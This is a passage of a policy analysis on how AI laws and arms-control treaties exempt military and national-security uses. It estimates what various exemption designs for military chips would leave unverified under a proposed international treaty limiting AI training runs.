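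Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, covers most cases where a system has both military and civilian uses. The Act applies to a system sold for both purposes. It also applies to a military system once someone uses it for civilian work, even temporarily. An army doesn't have to comply with the Act when it uses a civilian system for defense.

The company in the example would therefore have to follow the Act, although the ministry would not. If the company trained another model the next month solely for the ministry, the exclusion would probably cover that model. The same 10,000 chips would then do regulated work one month and unregulated work the next. Justinas Lingevičius of Vilnius University notes in Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act leaves a gap for military AI entering civilian life* that some European firms develop military AI and also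 supply the police.

The wording of the EU AI Act's national-security exclusion leaves some doubt about whether it covers military-only models. The exclusion mentions only "AI systems", while other paragraphs of Article 2 refer to "AI systems or AI models". *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) explains that the Act distinguishes the two because a model needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become a usable system. Read literally, the duties on large models could apply even to one sold only to an army. However, Article 2 leaves the member states' powers over national security untouched, and a ministry would surely rely on that.

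Article 2 of the AI Act also excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. But according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the Commission counts a model's life from the start of its main training run, and companies must notify it within two weeks once a model reaches 10^25 FLOP or they expect it to. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform that much computation in about 12 days. The Commission would learn how much computation the company used and how it made the estimate, which is useful for a limit on training but would not reveal other chips the company owned.

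### The Council of Europe

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature on September 5, 2024. Article 3 excludes activities that protect national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) reports that the exclusion applies regardless of who carries out the activity, so it can cover contractors as well as government agencies. Because an activity is excluded only for its purpose, the exclusion works much like the EU's.

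Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, states must still conduct exempt national-security activities in line with international human rights law and with respect for democratic institutions, according to the European Commission (2025). Opinio Juris is therefore putting it a little too strongly when it calls this a blanket exemption. National defense is excluded without any such condition, because the Council of Europe's founding statute keeps the organization out of defense.

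The convention also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most of the company's training run would therefore fall outside it, whoever the customers were. The convention would cover the banks' use of the finished model but not the ministry's.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which campaigned over the draft, pointed to older human-rights treaties as an alternative. ECNL (2023) argued that these treaties let a state restrict a right to protect national security only if the law clearly allows it and the restriction is necessary and proportionate. The right itself still applies. A chip agreement written this way would keep military clusters on the register and let a state limit particular checks if it could justify the limits. The managed access rules for chemical inspections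 work much like this.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act does not apply to AI that is solely for national defense or national security. A presidential decree defines which categories of AI qualify, so the government can change them without new legislation.

The Act puts its safety and transparency duties on businesses that develop or deploy generative AI and "high-impact" AI, according to the International Trade Administration (2025), a US agency. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, lists student assessment and decisions about public services among the high-impact areas. The company in the example would have to comply because its model is not solely for defense.

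China regulates AI through separate measures for particular services. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Because coverage depends on the activity, the measures would apply to a company's model when a bank used it to answer customers but not when officers used the same model inside a ministry.

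The Chinese measures regulate public services, so they need no exemption for the military. They therefore provide little evidence about whether Beijing would accept limits on military training runs.

### The United States

The US government separates civilian from military computing by what a system does. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on how federal agencies should use AI. It does not apply to AI inside a "national security system", a category that federal law reserves for work such as intelligence, military command and weapons. Routine administration such as payroll doesn't count, even at the Pentagon, but a contractor's system can qualify. The memorandum governs agencies, not their suppliers, so it wouldn't cover the company's training run for either customer.

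In August 2026, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to end confusion about how it would regulate the most powerful AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the federal rules were not public, so outsiders can't tell whether they treat military models differently.

California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The company would reach that amount in about four months with its 10,000 H100s, and selling to a ministry would not exempt it. But the law does not count lawful activity of the federal government as a catastrophic risk, and it lets developers remove national-security information from the documents they must publish.

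New York's RAISE Act also targets developers of very large models. The version the legislature passed in 2025 exempted universities, but only for their academic research. That is the closest any of these laws comes to an owner-based exclusion. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 covers employers whose AI discriminates against workers or applicants, so training a model would not trigger it, whoever the customer is.

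### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to:

- monitor their models for dangerous abilities and behavior
- have an internal team check that the monitoring works
- have an outside auditor or evaluator assess it
- have an independent committee of the board oversee the process

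The accord's commitments are voluntary and apply only to the companies. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, but nobody can enforce it in court. It needs no military exclusion because it puts no duties on the Pentagon or any other part of government.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the six companies' promises as covering both training and deployment, and does not limit them to particular customers. The promises would therefore apply to the model in the example if one of the six companies trained it, but not if another company did. The heads of Microsoft, Palantir and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. Palantir is a major Pentagon supplier, and AMD makes the processors in El Capitan.

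The signatories left open the possibility that governments would later turn the measures into law. Drafters would then have to decide how an outside auditor should treat a model that a company had adapted for classified work.

### Purpose is the usual test

| Rules | What decides whether they apply | Result for the company that sells one model to banks and a ministry |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Purpose: systems exclusively for defense or security are exempt | Covered, except for the ministry's own use |
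| Council of Europe convention | Activity: protecting national security is exempt, and so is defense | Banks' use covered, most training not |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Purpose: AI solely for defense or security is exempt | Covered |
| China's generative AI measures | Activity: only services to the public are covered | Covered when the model serves the public |
| US rules for federal agencies | Function: national security systems are exempt | Company not covered |
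| California's Senate Bill 53 | Size of the training run, with lawful federal activity left out of the risks | Covered above 10^26 FLOP |
| White House Accord | Whether the company signed | Covered by a voluntary promise, if it signed |

None of these rules exempts AI simply because a military owns it. Where the laws exempt military work, the exemption usually covers contractors too. If the chip rule copied the EU Act's exclusion, it could exempt a commercial data center that did only defense work, even though the military owned none of its chips.

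The word "exclusively" would narrow the exclusion. If negotiators applied it to whole clusters, a data center with even one civilian customer would have to be declared, as would France's Asgard, which is also meant for companies. A state could respond by moving its defense work into separate buildings. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) suggests that software suppliers may similarly develop one system that complies with the Act and another for security agencies.

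### Why a treaty might exempt the same things

One reason to expect a military exemption in a chip treaty is that AI rules often exclude defense or national-security work. The EU, the Council of Europe, South Korea and the White House budget office all did so in the rules described above. Many of the same governments would negotiate any wide agreement on chips, and their defense ministries would influence the terms.

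European governments have also pushed for broad national-security exclusions. In 2020, the EU's highest court ruled that the national-security exception to EU law covers only what governments do themselves, so EU law still applies when a state imposes duties on private companies. According to Verfassungsblog, member states responded in 2021 by trying to add an exception that also covered private companies to a draft law on electronic privacy. They then put almost the same wording into the AI Act and brought the idea into the Council of Europe's AI convention.

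That convention is the best evidence for the inference because it is a treaty. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes the convention's exemptions as the usual ones needed to satisfy many nations. But it is only one case, and China had no part in it. Schwab and colleagues note that no non-member state from continental East Asia helped negotiate the text.

### Why a treaty might not

Some of the exclusions reflect limits on the lawmaker's power. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states, and the AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market. The Council of Europe's statute excludes defense from its work, and American states cannot regulate the federal government's operations. None of these limits would apply to the United States and China, which can make agreements about their own armed forces.

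This explains only part of the European exclusion. Member states asked for more than the court had allowed, and the French-language *First Analysis of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) attributes the stronger wording partly to the states' wish to protect the EU's strategic autonomy. A government with that motive would probably also want an exemption in a treaty.

Most of these laws also differ from the chip rule in their aim, which is to protect consumers, workers and citizens from harm by people who use AI. Schwab and colleagues examined AI rules in 20 jurisdictions outside the United States and China, including the EU, and found that prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A government can exempt its army from a rule on using AI to grade students without deciding anything about training runs. The chip rule would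 limit what states can build, so rival states would care about military chips in a way that consumer regulators do not.

The EU's drafters gave a reason for the military exclusion that favors a treaty. Recital 24 calls public international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in military activities. *First Analysis* likewise considers the exclusion justified because rules on autonomous weapons should be international. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) suggests that the Act's method of sorting AI by risk could guide a separate military agreement. These statements are weak evidence of support for a treaty, since a government gives up nothing by recommending one that nobody has drafted, but they are hard to read as a refusal to consider one.

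Arms-control treaties have regulated armed forces directly, although the nuclear and chemical treaties exclude some military uses. A government that exempts its military from a domestic law may still accept military inspections under a treaty. In December 1987, the United States signed the INF Treaty and accepted resident Soviet inspectors. A month later, President Reagan signed the Computer Security Act, which set up security standards for the government's civilian computers but excluded military and intelligence systems.

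### How much the laws predict

A national-security exclusion in a country's AI law is weak evidence that its government would insist on exempting its military chips from a treaty, because governments that would accept military coverage have such exclusions too. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is an even chance that a government would insist. Suppose also that 95 percent of governments that would insist have an exclusion at home, as do 85 percent of those that would accept coverage. Finding an exclusion would then raise the chance that the government would insist only from 50 to 53 percent.

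The exclusions in AI laws are a better guide to whether a chip agreement would cover militaries if the agreement resembles those laws. A scheme that began as common rules for commercial data centers, run by trade or technology ministries, would very likely leave out armed forces. A pact in which the United States and China each wanted to limit the other's military projects would be more like the INF Treaty, and the exclusions would be a poor guide to it. The chip rule in the MIRI draft has features of both, since it would register commercial and military clusters.

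The laws are most useful for predicting what a ministry would ask for, which is probably an exemption defined by purpose that covers contractors and leaves the term "national security" broad. In the EU, a court can limit what that term covers, and it has ruled that road safety and the administration of justice don't qualify. Even so, Verfassungsblog describes how hard it is to separate national security from ordinary public security. The court's distinction depends partly on how serious and immediate a threat is, which a developer cannot know when building a system.

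The United States and China have no such court. Under the MIRI draft, a dispute over whether a data center was really doing defense work would go to the executive council, where both countries would have a veto.

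## What each kind of exemption would leave uncovered

A government could seek several arrangements for its military computers that fall between full inspection and complete exemption. To compare them, suppose an army has 10,000 H100-equivalents in three buildings, and companies in the same country hold another million.

| Design | What a rival would know about the army's chips | What could go unseen |
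|---|---|---|
| Full coverage | Where they are, how many there are and what they compute | Groups of 16 or fewer, clusters the army never declared, and training that fools the monitors |
| Declaration with lighter inspection | Where they are, how many there are, and probably whether they are training a model | The same, plus training that closer inspection would have caught |
| Declaration without inspection | Whatever the army reports | Anything the 10,000 chips compute, and any extra chips in the same buildings |
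| Exempt stock with a cap | The most chips the army may keep unmonitored | Anything those chips compute, and any chips above the cap if nobody can count them |
| Complete exclusion | Whatever spies and satellites find | Everything the army computes, on any number of chips |

The MIRI draft comes closest to an exemption that requires declaration but allows lighter inspection. Inspectors can already count chips and seal racks at a secret site, so this design would let rivals verify how many chips a site holds long before they could verify what the chips are used for.

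If nobody inspected the army's sites, satellites could confirm that the three buildings existed but not whether they held 10,000 chips or 20,000. Nuclear inspectors do not treat an unchecked report as evidence of compliance. In January 2026, the IAEA wrote to Iran that without reports on certain nuclear sites and access to verify them, it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use (IAEA, 2026).

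Other governments could try to check a cap on an army's exempt chips by subtracting the civilian chips from the country's total. But if companies held a million chips and the army held 10,000, failing to locate 1 percent of the companies' chips would produce an error as large as the army's whole stock. It would be easier to require the army to keep its exempt chips in one building and let inspectors count them at the door, which would keep the work inside secret.

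Complete exclusion would also weaken the rest of the agreement. New chips could lawfully leave the tracked supply every year, so the search for hidden clusters, which Koopmanschap and Barten describe as a one-time effort, would have to continue indefinitely.

### How fast an exempt stock could train a model

The times below assume that all the exempt chips work on one training run, at 10^15 operations per second each. The last column shows how long it would take to match the ability of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP today, if better algorithms cut the computation required by a factor of three each year.

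| Exempt stock, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Runs of 10^24 FLOP possible in a year | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Time to match that model three years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 | 16 years | 7 months |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | about 320 | 19 months | 3 weeks |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | about 3,200 | 58 days | 2 days |

All three stocks are far too large to exempt under a strict cap of 10^24 FLOP. An army with 1,000 exempt chips could exceed the cap in 12 days, so it could train more than 30 models of the forbidden size each year. The same chips could exceed the lower limit on modifying existing models, 10^23 FLOP, in 28 hours.

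A strict cap therefore needs full coverage, or lighter inspection that can still rule out training. Negotiators could try a numerical exemption, but the limit would have to be about 16 chips, and the draft already exempts groups of that size.

A warning system could allow a larger exemption, depending on which runs states must report. In 2024, Belfield described 10^26 FLOP as the usual level at which governments apply extra scrutiny. A run of that size would take about three years on 1,000 chips, about four months on 10,000, and less than 12 days on 100,000. A rival that wanted six months to respond could accept an exempt stock of 1,000 chips but not 10,000. If states had to report only runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP or more, 10,000 might be acceptable, because the army would need 19 months to complete one.

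Neither allowance would stay safe for long if algorithms kept improving. After three years, the army could use its 10,000 chips to match the larger model in three weeks. To keep the time at 19 months, the cap would have to fall to about 370 chips. Negotiators could write that reduction into the agreement, but it would commit the defense ministry to putting 96 percent of its exempt chips under monitoring within three years.

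An accurate chip count would provide much of the warning a rival needs, even if nobody saw what the chips were computing. A rival that knew the army had only 10,000 chips could calculate the earliest date the army might finish a large run. Declaration without inspection would not give the rival an accurate count, but adding a count at the facility entrance would.

Negotiators could also start with a weak design and strengthen it later. Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. Nonproliferation inspections began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. But it took 25 years to get from the standard nuclear safeguards agreement of 1972 to the 1997 protocol that greatly strengthened it. Negotiators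 could not wait that long to strengthen a chip agreement if the safe size of an exemption shrank by two-thirds each year.

### Nuclear fuel for submarines

INFCIRC/153, the standard agreement for IAEA inspections in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, has its own military exemption. The agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. However, the Non-Proliferation Treaty bans nuclear explosives but not other military uses, such as submarine reactors. A committee of the IAEA's board therefore negotiated paragraph 14, which lets a state take material out of inspection for such a use, according to the Vienna research center VCDNP (2023).

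The text, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints, attaches several conditions:

- The state must tell the IAEA about the activity and declare that it will not use the material for explosives in the meantime.
- It cannot use material that it has already promised to keep for peaceful purposes under IAEA safeguards.
- The exemption lasts only while the material is in the military activity. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use.
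- The state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and of any exports.
- The IAEA must agree to the arrangement, but only to matters such as timing and reporting. It does not approve the military activity or learn its secrets.

A chip agreement could borrow most of this. A ministry could keep its work secret but would have to report how many chips it had taken out of monitoring, what kind they were, and for how long. Rivals would then know how much computing power was unmonitored, which they would not know if the agreement excluded military chips entirely.

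The conditions would protect less for chips than for uranium. A bomb needs the uranium itself, so if a state diverted some, inspectors could find a shortage when the rest came back, after allowing for what the reactor had burned. But an army could train a forbidden model on exempt chips and return every chip in working order. A count of the exempt chips would limit how large a violation could be, but could not show that one had happened.

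Paragraph 14 is also largely untested. No state appears to have used it before Australia, which plans to acquire eight nuclear-powered, conventionally armed submarines through AUKUS, its partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States. The three partners told the IAEA's board on June 11, 2026, that Australia was still negotiating its arrangement (*Agenda item 11*, Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026). IAEA inspectors had already visited relevant sites and taken environmental samples. The partners promised that the agency would be able to confirm that Australia had diverted nothing, but did not explain how it would do so for fuel inside a warship.

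Some of the strongest restraints on Australia come from its suppliers. According to the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission, the partners' cooperation agreement allows the United Kingdom and the United States to transfer nuclear material and equipment only after Australia has its arrangement with the IAEA. Both suppliers must also report any nuclear material they transfer to states without nuclear weapons (IAEA, 2023), so inspectors will have a second record to compare with Australia's.

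Chip suppliers could apply the same pressure to a country that imports its chips. They could refuse to deliver to its army until the country agreed to the terms of an exemption, and then report each delivery. This would not restrain the United States, and it would restrain China less each year as Chinese production grew.

Other governments may have limited influence over the terms. The IAEA's director general will send the finished Australian arrangement to the agency's board, but in March 2026 the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission defended the agency's authority to negotiate confidentially with individual states. An article in InDepthNews argues that the AUKUS partners first claimed the right to set the standard themselves and gave way only after sustained criticism. It also predicts that the arrangements for Australia and Brazil, which is building its own nuclear submarine, will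 become precedents for countries such as Japan and South Korea. If the United States or China won a loose exemption for its chips, other militaries would probably ask for the same.

A separate exemption in INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA, at a state's request, to exempt up to one kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium. The IAEA usually estimates that a first plutonium bomb takes about eight kilograms, so the exempt amount is well short of what a violator would need.

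The one-kilogram limit also weights material by how useful it is for a bomb. Uranium enriched to 5 percent counts at only 1.25 percent of its weight, so a state could exempt 80 kilograms of it. Counting chips in H100-equivalents is similar, since an army could keep many slow processors or a few fast ones. If a state processes or stores exempt material together with inspected material, the agreement provides for inspections to resume. The equivalent rule for chips would end a server's exemption once someone connected it to a monitored cluster.

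### What the nuclear powers left out

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five states it recognizes as nuclear powers to accept inspections. In 1967, President Johnson offered to open American nuclear facilities to them anyway, except those that mattered to national security. According to the U.S. State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), the offer was meant to show that inspections would not put other countries' nuclear industries at a disadvantage, and it was critical to winning over Germany and Japan.

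The United States decides which of its facilities are eligible for IAEA inspection, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Additional Protocol Bulletin* (2008) explains, and the IAEA chooses a few of those to inspect. According to a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission page archived in 2009, the list of eligible facilities included more than 200 that the commission had licensed, four of which were sending accounting data to the IAEA. A notice in the Federal Register (2008) said the IAEA had selected about 18 facilities for inspection or monitoring since 1981.

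These inspections show other countries that American companies bear some of the same burden as their own companies, but they reveal nothing about the American arsenal. If the United States or China made a similar offer for chips, inspectors would see only the data centers the government chose to show them, and its rival would learn very little about its military computing.

The Additional Protocol that the United States brought into force in 2009 requires it to report more activities and lets inspectors visit more places. The protocol excludes cases where inspectors would gain access to "activities with direct national security significance", or to related locations or information. The NRC's *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* reproduces the clause.

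The word "direct" narrows the exclusion, as does its application to particular instances of access rather than whole categories of owner. The United States can also shield secrets while admitting inspectors under managed access. But the U.S. State Department says the United States has "sole discretion" over when to use the exclusion, and that the department or agency whose work is at stake decides. American officials drew up principles to guide these decisions, which no foreign government or international body can overrule.

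The American exclusion did little damage to the nuclear agreement, because the treaty already allows the United States to have nuclear weapons. The protocol does not limit those weapons, so secret activity behind the exclusion would not break any limit. In a chip agreement that limited training on both sides, the same clause would let each side hide the training that the other wanted to restrain. The exclusion is therefore a poor model for a mutual limit, although American negotiators would probably propose it, since the Senate has already accepted it.

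### Chemical weapons in military hands

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow members to keep stockpiles secret on national security grounds. They must declare and destroy all their chemical weapons, including those their armed forces hold, and the plants that made them. Scher and colleagues note that states have declared 97 production facilities and that inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them.

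The convention still lets armies work with poisons for some purposes, such as testing gas masks, but it keeps this exemption small. The types and quantities of chemicals have to fit the stated purpose, so a state could not justify hundreds of tonnes of nerve agent as material for testing masks. Each state may hold at most one tonne in total of the most dangerous agents, and it must make most of what it produces at a single small facility that inspectors visit.

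A chip agreement could apply both limits. A ministry that said it needed exempt chips for weather forecasting would have to show that its forecasts required that many, and keep them in one building where inspectors could count them. The limit based on purpose would be harder to apply to chips, because outsiders cannot easily tell how much computing an intelligence agency needs.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is good evidence that armed forces will accept inspectors at their own stocks, but their governments had already agreed to give up those weapons. Armies in a chip agreement would keep using their chips, so they would have many more operational secrets to protect from inspectors than an army destroying its nerve gas. Full coverage also did not guarantee honest declarations. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and left parts of its chemical weapons program out of its declaration.

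### Relabeling civilian chips as military

Under any option except full coverage, a state could gain by reclassifying civilian chips as military. Suppose a country's army has 5,000 exempt chips and its companies have a million monitored ones. If the defense ministry contracts for 5 percent of the companies' chips and declares them part of its national-security computing, the exempt stock grows to 55,000. The time needed to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP on exempt chips falls from about three years to three and a half months, without anyone buying, smuggling or moving a chip.

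Exemptions can extend to civilian sites. The U.S. State Department told the Senate that the United States would keep some nuclear activities undeclared even at sites in its civilian program, and that the IAEA knew and accepted this. If a chip agreement allowed the same exemption, a government could exempt one hall of a commercial data center and leave the rest under inspection.

How much relabeling would matter depends on the design:

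- Under full coverage, the label would change nothing.
- With lighter inspection, the state would gain weaker checks. The MIRI draft offers some protection, because the United States could veto lighter checks at a Chinese site, and China could do the same at an American one.
- With declaration but no inspection, rivals would see the army's total rise and would lose sight of what the added chips were doing.
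- Under a cap, the state could relabel chips only until it reached the limit.
- Under a complete exclusion, the chips would disappear from the register. Rivals might notice that it had shrunk, but they could not tell whether the chips were now analyzing satellite images or training a model.

Relabeling would often be innocent. Armed forces already rent commercial computing, and they would rent more in a crisis, which is when rivals would be most suspicious. A rule against relabeling would need to allow ordinary growth in these rentals, up to a limit.

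Some of the conditions in paragraph 14 would help. Chips that a company had bought under a promise of civilian use could be permanently ineligible for exemption, as some nuclear material is. The state would also have to report the new total of exempt chips after each exemption. The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice before anyone transfers chips, but a chip may be relabeled without being moved, so negotiators would have to require notice for a change of status as well.

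A time limit alone would not be enough. If the 55,000 chips were exempt for only 90 days, they could still perform 4.3 × 10^26 operations, close to the largest training runs known when the draft appeared. Negotiators could instead limit chip-days, the number of exempt chips multiplied by the days they are outside monitoring. Under a limit of 365,000 chip-days, for example, an army could use 1,000 exempt chips for a year or 10,000 for about five weeks. That is 6 percent of the roughly 5.8 million chip-days needed for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but more than 30 times the roughly 11,600 needed for a run of 10^24 FLOP.

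The allowance would have to cover the whole life of the agreement, because if it reset each year, engineers could complete a large training run by spreading it over several years.
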